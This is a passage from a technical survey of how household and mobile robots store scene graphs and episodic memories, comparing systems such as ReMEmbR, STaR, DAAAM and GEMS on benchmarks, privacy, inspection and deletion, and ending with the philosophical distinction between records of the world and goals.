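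Newer graphs store affordances in more detail. *OP3DSG* (2026) labels every object and interactive part, such as a handle, with the physical actions it permits, including "rotate" and "pinch pull". Rotondi and colleagues distinguish these physical affordances from *telic* affordances, which describe what an object's function brings about. For example, a button affords pressing, and its telic affordance is turning on the light. *Open-Vocabulary Functional 3D Scene Graphs for Real-World Indoor Spaces* (2025) records such links as edges between objects and their controls.

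A telic edge records what an object such as a light switch is for, so it remains true when nobody wants the light on. It is not a goal, although "telic" comes from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In *MomaGraph* (2025), the goal came from a person's request. Researchers told a robot "I need better lighting", and it had to use a graph linking controls to lights to work out which switch or remote control would help. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

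Affordances also depend on the robot. A robot can place things on a shelf only if it can reach the shelf, which is one reason Agarwal and colleagues doubt that a graph can list every affordance in advance. In one of their tests, obstacles or height put two of three teddy bears out of reach, which the system detected by checking where the robot could stand.

An instruction can also turn an ordinary map entry into a target. In *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot has to find objects that have moved and return them to their initial locations. The map supplies every destination, but without the task those locations would only record where the objects used to be.

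The less an instruction specifies, the more of the goal the planner has to fill in. When Rana and colleagues asked SayPlan to "take care of the dirty plate in the lunchroom", it planned to put the plate in the dishwasher and switch the machine on. The model based the washing, which the instruction hadn't mentioned, on the plate's condition and general knowledge about plates. But the instruction did determine which problem the robot would address. The kitchen with the dishwasher also had bins of badly sorted rubbish, the subject of another test instruction, and the plan for the plate left them alone.

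## How does a robot remember past events, and what is lost in the record?

A planner like SayPlan needs to know where things are now. But a person might also ask a robot when it last saw the cat, or tell it to go back to the room where someone dropped a glass. These requests require an episodic memory. Most of the recent designs start from camera video, which is too bulky to search in full, so each has to discard some information.

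### Turning video into a searchable log

*ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that later systems still use as a baseline. While the robot drives, its software cuts the video into 3-second segments. A vision-language model receives six frames from each segment and writes a caption, and a second model turns the caption into an embedding. The software stores the caption and its embedding, along with the robot's position and the time, in a vector database, which can quickly find the stored embeddings closest to a new one. Half an hour of driving produces 600 entries.

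The captions have to exist before anyone asks a question, so the captioning model has no information about which details will matter later.

To answer a question, a language model can search the database for captions similar to some text, entries recorded near a position, or entries recorded around a time. It repeats this for up to three rounds, stopping early if it judges that it has found enough to answer. The answer has separate fields for text, position, time and duration, so the robot's navigation software can use the position directly.

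*STaR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "When did you last see the forklift?" Suppose a warehouse robot is asked this at 14:39, having passed the forklift at 14:02, 14:10 and 14:31. The language model first searches for "forklift" and retrieves the five most similar captions, regardless of when they were stored. If the robot spent a minute beside the forklift at 14:02, it will have stored twenty nearly identical captions, which could take all five places. The model should then search again, perhaps for entries after 14:10 or for "a yellow vehicle carrying a pallet", in case a later caption used different words. If it finds the 14:31 entry, it can answer "8 minutes ago". If it stops after the first search, it will answer "37 minutes ago", and none of the captions it retrieved will contradict that.

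### The NaVQA benchmark

To test the design, Anwar and colleagues created a benchmark called NaVQA from seven recordings of a wheeled robot driving around a university campus. Five robotics experts wrote 210 questions about stretches of these recordings. About a third of the questions ask for a position and another third for a yes or no. The rest ask for a time, a duration or a short description. A position counts as correct if it is within 15 metres of the right answer, and a time if it is within 2 minutes. That may be close enough on a campus, but most flats are less than 15 metres across.

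Using GPT-4o to search, ReMEmbR answered 72% of questions correctly for stretches under 2 minutes, 56% for stretches of 2 to 7 minutes, and 61% for longer ones. On the longest stretches, accuracy fell to 50% with only one round of searching, and to 38% when each caption covered 12 seconds instead of 3. These results are from 2024, and newer language models do better with the same design.

Anwar and colleagues also tried ReMEmbR on a robot in an office. After a 25-minute drive to build its memory, the robot could lead someone to a shelf with chips, or to a lobby with large windows when they asked for a nice view. When someone asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain, because the caption for the fountain read "silver machine". ReMEmbR searches and reasons over captions alone, so it could not check the caption against a picture.

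The benchmark had faults. In *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025) found that the prompts for several methods included worked examples that were also test questions. For questions about an object's location, the annotators had marked where the robot stood when it saw the object, which favours systems that store the robot's position. Gorlo and colleagues also built an extended version, OC-NaVQA, to test longer memories.

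### Describing objects instead of moments

ReMEmbR ties each caption to a moment, so if five captions mention a chair, the log doesn't show whether the robot saw five chairs or one chair five times. DAAAM, a system by Gorlo and colleagues, instead attaches its descriptions to objects in a 4D scene graph. It uses Khronos to track objects and group their sightings into fragments.

Describing every object in every frame would take too long for a moving robot. DAAAM therefore finds the smallest number of frames that together show every object in a short stretch of video, and allows one more. It then assigns each object to the chosen frame that shows it best, preferring views where the object is large and central. A captioning model describes all the objects in these frames in one batch.

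If DAAAM later matches two fragments to the same object, it keeps both descriptions and the period each one covers. For example, it could describe a fridge as closed at 9:00 and open at 9:40. A language model can search this graph for objects, regions, or information about the robot itself.

On OC-NaVQA, DAAAM's question accuracy was 53.6% higher in relative terms than the best competing system's, and its position errors were 21.9% smaller. DAAAM had trouble with small objects and with questions such as whether the robot was driving on the left side of the pavement. The graph contained the information needed to answer the pavement question, but the language model could not easily work out the answer with the search tools it had.

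### Choosing which memories to read

Repetition can also make a robot miss information when it reads its memory. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that ReMEmbR keeps adding similar entries, which make the useful ones harder to find. STaR addresses this problem when it retrieves memories. It stores captions, 3D pieces of objects, and about one image per second, and links each caption to the pieces that were in view.

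For a new question, STaR collects every caption above a similarity threshold and lists the 3D pieces linked to those captions. It then merges neighbouring pieces into clusters, starting with the pair that has the lowest cost

*d* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) × *JS*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two clusters' shares of all the pieces. *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently the clusters relate to the search terms and is 0 if there is no difference. Merging stops when the next merge would lose too much information about the question. STaR then keeps only the best-matching caption for each cluster.

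In the forklift example, the twenty captions from 14:02 would now fill one place instead of five. If the forklift stood somewhere else at 14:10 and 14:31, those sightings would have their own clusters and be more likely to reach the language model. If the forklift never moved, the best-matching caption might not be the latest one. However, STaR also stores a list of detection times with each 3D piece.

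Yuan and colleagues compared STaR with ReMEmbR on the NaVQA questions that the recordings could answer. On the longest stretches of recording, STaR got 77% of position questions right and ReMEmbR 49%. ReMEmbR had retrieved an entry from the right time for 80% of those questions, so it often gave the wrong place even when it had found the evidence. Both systems got 88% of questions about time right. The position gap remained in a simulated warehouse full of similar-looking boxes, where STaR scored 67% and ReMEmbR 39%, with answers there counted as right if they were within 5 metres.

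STaR's images take up much more space than its text. For 36 minutes of memory, the captions took up 15.7 megabytes, the 3D pieces 158 megabytes and the images 4.3 gigabytes. At that rate, a robot recording around the clock would add about 0.6 gigabytes of captions and 170 gigabytes of images each day.

### Keeping the picture

*RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stores an embedding of each video frame instead of a caption, along with the frame itself, the position and the time. As with CLIP, a text search for "a blue hat with a pink bow" can find the right frame without a caption that mentions the bow. A vision-language model then uses the retrieved frames to answer the question.

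RAVEN's strongest comparison with ReMEmbR uses FindingDory, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has already moved objects from place to place. Across 5,870 questions, RAVEN succeeded 35.1% of the time and ReMEmbR 27.3%. A vision-language model that received the video frames directly did better than both, at 38.2%. On the longest histories, with about 3,000 frames each, RAVEN led with 32.2%, compared with 28.2% for that model and 25.2% for ReMEmbR. RAVEN retrieved only about 7% of the stored frames per question.

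Hu and colleagues report larger gains on their own benchmark. On 21 questions from real robot runs, RAVEN scored 92.4% and ReMEmbR 76.7%. But for this test they replaced ReMEmbR's text embedding model with one that also handles images. That change lowered its accuracy on NaVQA from 61.9% to 41.9%. With its original embedding model and a stronger language model, Gemini 3 Pro, ReMEmbR scored 74.3% on NaVQA and RAVEN 75.2%. The FindingDory result is more convincing because ReMEmbR scored about the same there with either embedding model.

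A robot can also keep captions to search and images to check them against. *LVMem* (Khoruzhaya, Kalmykov and colleagues, 2026) links each stored description to a source image. In one test, systems had to give the colour of a horse sculpture. ReMEmbR's captions described the sculpture as metal, and DAAAM's description mentioned a reflective surface, so both systems answered that it was silvery. LVMem opened the image, which showed that the sculpture was brown.

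When Khoruzhaya and colleagues added five images to each prompt, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 66.7% to 77.3%, but the average position error grew from 60 to 72 metres. They suggest that the language model gave more weight to the pictures and less to the coordinates in the text.

Better captions achieved almost as much on yes-or-no questions without any images. The researchers switched to a newer captioning model and gave it stricter instructions to state each object's colour and number and never mention what is absent. Accuracy rose to 76.1% and the position error fell to 44 metres. A caption such as "no ATM is visible" has an embedding close to that of a question about an ATM, so a search would retrieve it even though it can't help. But the fuller captions also mentioned common objects such as bike racks about ten times as often, which made it harder to find the right one.

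In the main comparison on OC-NaVQA, with GPT-5 Mini as the reader, LVMem got 76.6% of yes-or-no questions right, DAAAM 73.3% and ReMEmbR 56.7%. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, LVMem still got 76.1%, while DAAAM fell to 43.5%. The usefulness of DAAAM's graph seems to depend heavily on which model reads it.

### Combining a graph with a log

*VL-MemKnG* (Lukina, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) records video in both a log and a knowledge graph. For the log, the system writes a caption for every two seconds of video and stores it with text and image embeddings. A language model extracts objects, attributes and spatial relations from the captions to build the graph. For each question, the system searches both the log and the graph, and a language model ranks the video frames that support an answer.

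Lukina and colleagues tested this on 262 questions about eight long walks. The system's top-ranked frame was relevant 66.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best graph-only version. The log helped most with questions about repetition and the order of events. On order questions, such as which area the camera reached first, the ranking score for the top frame rose from about 0.42 to 0.72. On questions that asked for a description of a scene, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

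Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the video frames again for every question, had a relevant frame among its top three 85.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for VL-MemKnG. But Gemini took 28 seconds per question, while VL-MemKnG took 1.3. VL-MemKnG uses tokens to build its memory first, but after about 20 questions it has used fewer in total than Gemini. Its graph is built from the captions, so a wrong caption affects both stores. The system also can't yet update the graph as new video arrives.

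### Which moments are worth storing?

Most of these systems write entries at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to DAAAM that stores an event only when the camera's view is surprising.

A video model called V-JEPA 2 turns the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers. The software compares each number *z* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number over a recent window, and averages the result:

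*s* = average of |*z* − μ| / σ

If every number is two standard deviations from its recent mean, *s* is 2. The system stores an event when *s* peaks well above its usual level. Each event consists of eight frames, the time, the robot's position and the surprise score. Leaves moving in the wind change many pixels but should have little effect on V-JEPA 2's numbers, whereas a person opening a door can produce a clear peak. In the tests, this rule kept 1.7% of frames, or 1.28 events per minute.

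To test whether surprise was a good criterion, the researchers also stored the same number of events at regular intervals and at random moments. The table shows averages over three runs on OC-NaVQA.

| Memory | Question accuracy | Position error | Time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAAM alone | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| With events at regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| With events at random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
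| With surprising events | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

More than half of the gain in accuracy came from storing any images at all. Choosing images by how surprising they were added another 3.5 percentage points, a modest difference on seven recordings, and was the only method that reduced errors about time. Gorlo and colleagues think this is because people tend to refer to surprising events when they ask about the past.

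Surprise measures a change in the view, which may have little to do with whether an event matters. If a robot runs out of battery while washing up, the sink looks the same before and after, so the rule might not store the interruption. The researchers acknowledge that a striking object will trigger a new entry each time it reappears.

### Errors from repeated rewriting

A robot can also save space by summarising its records. Torne and colleagues' robot revised a short text summary after each step of a single task. A robot that runs for months could do the same, but each revision might introduce mistakes.

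Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how repeated rewriting affects the memory of software agents. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without any memory, then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise a set of written lessons after each one. After repeated passes, GPT-5.4 solved only 54% of the puzzles when it used these lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both sets of lessons came from the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

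Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A model scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower when it updated its lessons batch by batch than when it wrote them in one pass. More capable models had the problem too. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of puzzles without memory. When it managed its own notes, it reached 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps.

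One cause was that the models dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A household robot might record that it washed a cup by hand on Tuesday because the dishwasher was full. After several rewrites, this record of an event could become "wash the cup by hand", which reads like an instruction even though nobody gave one.

Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their original records mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge everything. But keeping everything also causes problems. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, raw logs typically grow unchecked, and many entries lack a source or a time.

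Linking each summary to its original record would let a reader check the summary. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of these failures to the agent following a stored item. The paper proposes linking each lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent can revisit the run and correct the lesson.

### What was seen, what the robot did, and why

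An event record can hold what the robot saw, what it did, and why it did it. All the robot systems in this section store what the robot saw, as captions, object descriptions, embeddings or images. They vary in how well they connect objects with events. *GESTO* (2026) criticises most scene graphs for leaving out both when things happened and the activities that link objects to the people who use them. LVMem's descriptions do include what people are doing and wearing.

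Records of the robot's own actions are mostly limited to movement. ReMEmbR, DAAAM, STaR, RAVEN, LVMem and the surprise-based system all store the robot's position over time, so a language model can work out how long the robot was inside a building. VL-MemKnG uses ordinary video and stores times without measured positions. None of the seven has a separate field for actions such as grasping or wiping. In FindingDory, RAVEN has to infer from video frames that the robot put an object down, and a camera may not show whether a grasp succeeded. Gorlo and colleagues note in their study of surprise that some other robot memories store the robot's own logs alongside the captions. Such logs could contain the commands the robot sent to its arm.

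None of the seven systems has a field for the third kind, the reason for an action. That reason might be a person's instruction, a step in a plan, or a problem such as a low battery. For example, the last entry for Monday evening might show three dirty plates in the sink at 18:42, with the robot standing in front of them. The robot may have stopped because its battery was low, because someone told it to leave the rest, or because it had been asked to wash only the glasses. All three histories could produce the same entry, but the robot's task is unfinished only in the first.

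One extra line of text recording the instruction and the reason for stopping would distinguish these histories, which a higher-resolution camera would not do. That line would take up a tiny fraction of the space of a single image. These designs probably omit this information because of what their benchmarks measure. NaVQA, for example, includes questions about what the robot saw, where and when, but has no category for questions about why it did something.

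## Which kinds of memory can a person inspect and correct?

How easily a person can inspect or correct a robot's memory of their home depends largely on the memory's format. Suppose a robot has been mapping a flat for a month. A resident might ask it to list everything it has stored about the bedroom, or to show what has changed since last week. They might also want to check its record that the blue mug has a chipped rim, delete its record of the pill bottle on the bedside table, or find anything in its memory that works as a goal or a preference.

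*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory, partly because agents can wrongly infer people's preferences and characteristics. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers gave families privacy switches and limited when the robot took pictures. Some participants still found the system intrusive, and the researchers suggest letting families see the data a robot has captured.

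### Three ways to store a room

A scene graph stores a mug as a node with fields that a person can read. A neural field has no entry for the mug. In the standard design, it is a network

*F*(**x**, **d**) = (**c**, σ)

that takes a point **x** and a viewing direction **d** and returns a colour **c** and a density σ, which measures how much the point blocks light. To render a picture, software queries many points along each pixel's line of sight and blends the results. Training adjusts the network's weights until the rendered pictures match the robot's photographs. The same weights can affect the mug, the counter and the wall, so no particular part of the file is the mug.

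A Gaussian map is a list of blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, orientation, size, opacity and colour (Ong, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Splatting as a Unified Representation for Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*). Each Gaussian takes up about 236 bytes, so a million take up about 236 megabytes. Software can change Gaussians individually, but a mug consists of many Gaussians, and none is labelled "mug". Developers can make the map searchable by attaching an embedding to each Gaussian. Ong and colleagues compress CLIP's 512-number embeddings to 24 numbers for this purpose.

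Neural maps can save a lot of memory. *LAMP* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the CLIP embedding of the view from a given camera position and orientation. The robot also keeps a sparse graph of positions without embeddings. When someone asks for a "red oak tree", the software finds the position whose predicted view best matches those words and plans a route to it. It then adjusts the destination in small steps to improve the match.

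The test used a simulated city district of 1.6 by 1.8 kilometres. A search succeeded if the robot ended within 20 metres of the object. "Large" means at least one cubic metre.

| Map | Memory | Success, large objects | Success, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 12-metre cells | 0.055 GB | 8% | 0% |
| 30,000 stored embeddings | 0.057 GB | 41% | 21% |
| LAMP | 0.057 GB | 67% | 42% |
| 2 million stored embeddings | 3.962 GB | 67% | 47% |
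| Grid with 40-centimetre cells | 56.34 GB | 83% | 36% |

LAMP roughly matched the larger set of stored embeddings with about a seventieth of the memory. The fine grid was better at finding large objects but needed about a thousand times as much memory as LAMP. LAMP assumes that the environment never changes, so the published version couldn't record that someone had moved the mug.

The next table compares the three formats on the resident's five requests.

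| Request | Scene graph | Neural field | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a room's contents | Print the nodes under the room | Query points or render views | Render views, then run an object detector to get names |
| Check one claim | Read the field | Render a view, if the field stores colour | Render a view |
| Delete one object | Delete its node and edges | Usually retrain on edited images | Delete its Gaussians, after working out which they are |
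| Show what changed | Compare dated states, if the graph keeps them | Compare saved copies of the network | Render one view at two dates, if the map keeps its history |
| Find a goal or preference | Search the field names and text | No entries to search | No field for one, but a view may show a written note |

### Listing a room and checking a claim

The graph gives the most readable list, but it includes only what the system detected and the fields its designers chose. It may also be only part of the memory. Pangaliman and colleagues point out that the 48-megabyte figure for a Hydra graph excludes the underlying mesh, whose size depends on the scene. A resident could therefore read every node without seeing all the shapes stored for the bedroom.

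With a Gaussian map, a person can look around the stored room from almost any angle without knowing what to search for. But the view is a reconstruction and can contain errors. Ong and colleagues note that the map doesn't explicitly encode free or hidden space, so a corner that looks empty may be one the robot never saw.

Neural fields have a similar problem. Pangaliman and colleagues warn that neural fields return confident answers about places the robot has not observed, and that training on new observations can overwrite what the weights encoded about regions observed earlier. In a real building, LAMP guided a robot to some drinks although none of the positions in its graph had a view of them. The network had trained on at least 10,000 images of that floor, some of which may have shown the drinks. Its answer could have come from those images or from a prediction based on what such places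 usually contain. LAMP estimates its uncertainty, but that estimate doesn't identify a photograph that a person could check.

### Showing what changed

Most Gaussian maps either assume a static scene or keep only its latest state. *Gaussian Episodic Memory for Long-Term Spatiotemporal Reasoning* (Chen, Werby and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEMS, a system that also keeps past states.

GEMS builds a full map on the robot's first visit. On each later visit, it selects camera images from well-spaced positions and renders the old map from exactly the same positions. Any difference between an image and its rendering should then come mostly from a change in the room. GEMS scores each pixel with

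*c* = 1 − (0.3 *S* + 0.7 *D*)

*S* measures how similar the two pictures are in their local visual structure. *D* is the cosine similarity of features from DINOv3, an image model, and depends more on what the pictures show. Suppose someone takes the mug off the counter. If *S* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.4 where the mug used to be, the change score is 0.57. If sunlight falls on the mug instead, *S* might be 0.6 and *D* 0.95, for a score of 0.16. GEMS marks pixels above a threshold as changed and groups neighbouring ones into regions.

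It then uses depth to work out what kind of change has occurred. For each pixel, it computes

δ = (rendered depth − observed depth) / observed depth

If the old map shows the mug at 1 metre and the camera now measures 1.5 metres to the wall behind it, δ is −0.33. Enough such pixels in a region trigger a *Remove* operation. If a cereal box now stands in front of the mug at 0.8 metres, δ is +0.25, which points to an *Add* operation. GEMS keeps the mug's Gaussians in the map in this case, whereas DovSG's rule would remove them. A region can trigger both operations, for example when someone swaps one object for another. If it triggers neither, GEMS *refines* the region by adjusting its existing Gaussians, which covers changes such as a new picture in a frame.

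GEMS keeps the history by giving every Gaussian a lifespan [*b*, *d*), where *b* is the visit that added it and *d* is the visit that removed it, or infinity if it is still present. Removing the mug on visit 2 changes its Gaussians' lifespans from [0, ∞) to [0, 2) but leaves the Gaussians in the file. Refining a region ends the old Gaussians' lifespans and adds adjusted copies. To recover the room as it was on visit *t*, GEMS selects every Gaussian with *b* ≤ *t* < *d*. The mug therefore appears in the map for visit 1 but not in the map for visit 2.

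The stored memory consists only of these Gaussians and the selected camera positions, with no photographs. It numbers visits instead of dating them, so someone would need a separate record of visit dates to show what has changed since last week.

When a person asks a question, a language model searches this memory with tools. One renders the scene from the same camera position on several visits, so the model can compare, for example, how a counter looked on Monday and on Friday. Another renders a better view of something unclear. A segmentation tool picks out an object only after a question mentions it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which objects to name.

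In tests on real scenes, updating the map took one to two minutes, which was 18 to 26 times faster than GaME, an earlier method for updating Gaussian maps. The pictures were somewhat less accurate than those of the best competing method.

### Does it help to keep the appearance?

To test GEMS, Chen and colleagues wrote 473 questions about 15 scenes, 3 real and 12 synthetic, each visited at least three times. Nearly a third of the questions contain a false premise, such as a change that never happened. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a percentage, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

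| System | What it keeps | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | Gaussians | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| GEMS with images instead | Every colour and depth image | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| STaR | Captions, 3D pieces and images | 44.8% | 35.5% |
| ReMEmbR | Captions | 28.3% | 35.3% |
| DAAAM | Object descriptions in a graph | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Language model alone | Nothing | 25.0% | 31.8% |

DAAAM and ReMEmbR did only slightly better than a model guessing blind. Their stored descriptions may leave out details such as which way a chair was facing.

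But the Gaussians account for only part of GEMS's lead. The system in the second row uses GEMS's question-answering software with ordinary images. It also beats STaR, which keeps images too, so much of the advantage seems to come from how GEMS searches. Every system used the same language model, Qwen3.5. DAAAM's accuracy has varied widely with the model that reads its graph, so a different model might have narrowed the gap.

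Removing GEMS's two main view-rendering tools lowered its score from 65.1% to 58.5% on the 245 questions for which it had used them. GEMS did worse than the image version in real scenes because noisy sensors produced imperfect maps, and views rendered far from the robot's original path sometimes contained false details. The synthetic scenes had perfect depth data and camera positions.

Finding an object from a description also depends on visual detail. On a standard set of such descriptions, GEMS located the right object 58.9% of the time, while ConceptGraphs did so 16.0% of the time. KeySG, a scene graph that also keeps images, reached 49.8%, so a graph can recover much of the missing detail by linking its nodes to images.

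### What the extra detail costs

After four visits to one of the real scenes, GEMS took up 1.95 gibibytes, or 0.98 at half precision. The selected images would have taken 2.73 gibibytes, and all the images 3.94. Each visit's images add the same amount of data, while GEMS grows only where something has changed, so its advantage should increase in a home where most things stay put.

A map's saved size can be far smaller than the memory a robot needs to build it. In their survey, Pangaliman and colleagues measured both for several systems in one simulated room. Building an 8-megabyte neural map took 1.3 gigabytes of working memory, and building a 47-megabyte one took 10 gigabytes. SplaTAM, which builds Gaussian maps, used 14 gigabytes for a 254-megabyte map. Much of this memory holds temporary training data, so a robot that only reads a finished map might need far less, but they didn't measure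 that case.

A robot's onboard computer often has 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory in total. Ong and colleagues divide the map into sections and keep only nearby ones in the graphics processor's memory. In one indoor scene, this cut memory use from 13.36 to 8.28 gigabytes.

### Deleting one object

Software deletes the pill bottle from a scene graph by removing its node and edges. The bottle may still appear in the mesh, in saved images or in a caption of the bedside table, so a complete deletion has to remove it from those too.

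In a Gaussian map, it is hard to tell which Gaussians belong to the bottle. Many Gaussians can contribute to a single pixel, so outlining the bottle in a picture isn't enough to identify them. In *GaussianDS* (2026), each Gaussian has a learned semantic attribute, and the software deletes the Gaussians whose attribute matches the requested object. *Triangle Splatting+* (2025) uses opaque triangles instead. Only one triangle determines each pixel, so outlines of the object in the robot's pictures identify the triangles to delete.

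Deleting an object from a map can leave traces of it. *Remove360* (Kocour, Benbihi and Sattler, 2025) evaluates software that deletes objects from Gaussian maps, using photographs of 11 real scenes taken before and after objects were physically removed. One test measures how well a segmentation model outlines the object in renderings from before and after the deletion. If the overlap with the correct outline falls from 0.8 to 0.1, for example, the deletion has mostly worked. In some scenes, the model still found an object that a person could no longer see.

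The Remove operation in GEMS only closes a lifespan. If the resident puts the pill bottle in a drawer, the current map will no longer show it, but anyone can still render last week's bedside table with the bottle on it. To delete all trace of the bottle, GEMS would have to erase the bottle's Gaussians from every visit, including old copies left by refinement, and recompute the image features it stores to speed up searches.

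Neural fields are harder to edit because it is hard to identify which weights to change. *Removing Objects From Neural Radiance Fields* (Weder, Garcia-Hernando and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by editing the photographs. A user marks the object, an image model fills in what might be behind it, and the software trains a new field on the filled-in pictures that are most consistent with one another. The result can look convincing, but the image model has invented the surface behind the object.

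Deletion can also remove something the robot needs later. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) describes a test with three households in which an illness changed where people kept things, first on day 14 and again on day 32. At the start of the second illness, the robot's search performance dropped by 29.2 points when it had kept its sightings from the first illness and by 44.5 points when it had not. The difference of 15.3 points had an uncertainty of 23.1 points and came mostly from one household, so it is only weak evidence that removing the sightings hurts later searches.

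### Details that nobody listed

The visual detail that lets GEMS answer unexpected questions can also expose private things. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation*, store raw colour and depth images so that the robot doesn't have to know in advance what people will ask about. Those images could also show a bank letter on the desk. *SplatQ* (2026), which presents a compression method, acknowledges that discarding the photographs and keeping a compressed Gaussian map doesn't guarantee privacy either.

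A developer could store less in the first place. *Can we make NeRF-based visual localization privacy-preserving?* (2025) proposes a neural field that holds only shapes and segment labels. When the researchers tried to reconstruct images from it, they recovered no texture or fine detail, so the letter would be unreadable.

But hiding a room's appearance doesn't hide its layout, and a format that people can't read is not necessarily private. Some robots locate themselves with a network that matches image pixels to 3D positions. In *Seeing Through the Weights*, Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the geometry of rooms, along with approximate colours, from such networks, although several papers had described them as private by design because they store no images or explicit map. A resident may therefore be unable to read a map that a skilled attacker can partly reconstruct.

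Readable maps can also reveal more than their labels suggest. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) studied what a robot reveals when it sends another program only the data needed for one task. The study used 120 simulated household scenes, keeping 20 for the final tests.

For navigation, they compared three maps of free space, none of which included object names. A planner completed all 1,000 trips with each map. The researchers then altered each map slightly and tried to match it to the right scene among the 20, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They succeeded 97.0% of the time with the full layout, 53.2% with the layout after removing its absolute position and scale, and 78.2% with a bare network of connections, which contains no distances. In a second set of simulated homes, the match rates for the last two maps ranked in the opposite order, so removing more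 information didn't reliably give more privacy.

An object's position and size can also reveal what it is. For collision checking, the robot sent only unlabelled boxes with positions and sizes. A classifier trained on other scenes guessed the objects' categories from these boxes with an F1 score of 0.704, averaged over about 90 categories, compared with 0.002 for always choosing the most common category. Rounding the positions and sizes lowered the score to 0.556 but made collision checking less accurate. If a resident deletes the label "pill bottle" but leaves the box, an observer may still guess what the object is.

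These results come from simulation, and the matching test used altered copies of the same maps instead of new scans. They still show that a person can't reliably tell what information a memory reveals by reading its labels.

Inspection also takes effort. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that even when memory is visible and editable, users have to notice what a system should never have kept, then fix it one item at a time. The paper focuses instead on what AI memory should exclude by default. For a household robot, that could mean never recording papers on a desk.

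### Finding a goal or preference

A person can search a graph or a text log for field names such as "target location" or words such as "wants". *HiMe* (2026) describes a text memory that a robot can query, add to, update and delete from, giving a reason each time. When something changes, the robot creates a new record and marks the old one as past. Records must come from direct visual evidence or a user's explicit instructions. The memory could therefore contain both "the mug is on the counter" and "the user wants the mug in the cupboard". Each record has tags, text and a link to an image, but no field marks it as a fact or a request, so a person would have to read the text to tell.

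A robot can follow a goal that isn't stored as readable text, though. Xu and Ayday also tested five ways to tell a robot's planning software which object to go to: the object's name, its coordinates, a region, an anonymous number and a point in a route graph. The robot succeeded 99.5% of the time with each. An attacker could work out the object's category every time from the name, but rarely from the other four. Hiding the category protects privacy but makes inspection harder. A resident who searched for "mug" would miss a goal stored as three coordinates, although the robot would act on it just as reliably.

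Neither a Gaussian map nor LAMP's network has a field for goals, and LAMP's network receives its target from the person's request. But a Gaussian map could preserve a handwritten note on the fridge that reads "water the plants on Friday". If a vision-language model later renders that view and can read the note, it will have an instruction that nobody gave the robot and that a search of labels would not find.

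## What separates a record of the world from a record of a goal?

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up identical. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects the basket.

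Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied.

A robot's memory might contain the entry "blue mug: top cupboard", which could record either where the mug is or where it should be. To find out which, we can put the mug on the counter and let the robot see it there. If the robot changes the entry to "counter", the entry was a record of the world. If it keeps the entry and puts the mug in the cupboard, the entry was working as a goal. In general, a record functions as a goal if the system responds to a mismatch between the record and the world by changing the world and not the record. We call this the mismatch test.

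The test resembles a definition by the philosopher Michael Smith, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. On Smith's account, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person perceives dry weather, whereas a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes the person to bring rain about.

### A map leaves the goal open

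The formal definition of a planning problem also separates the goal from the description of the world. It has five parts: the possible states, the available actions, the transitions (which state each action leads to), the starting state and the goal.

Take a flat with a study, a hall and a kitchen in a row, from left to right. The robot can be in any room, and a mug can be in any room or in the robot's gripper. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 states.

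| Part of the problem | In this flat | Does a map help? |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 combinations of robot and mug positions | Yes, it lists the rooms and objects |
| Actions | Move left, move right, pick up, put down | Partly, if it stores affordances |
| Transitions | Moving right from the hall leads to the kitchen | Partly, through the links between rooms |
| Starting state | Robot in the hall, mug in the kitchen | Yes |
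| Goal | Mug in the study, or robot in the study | No |

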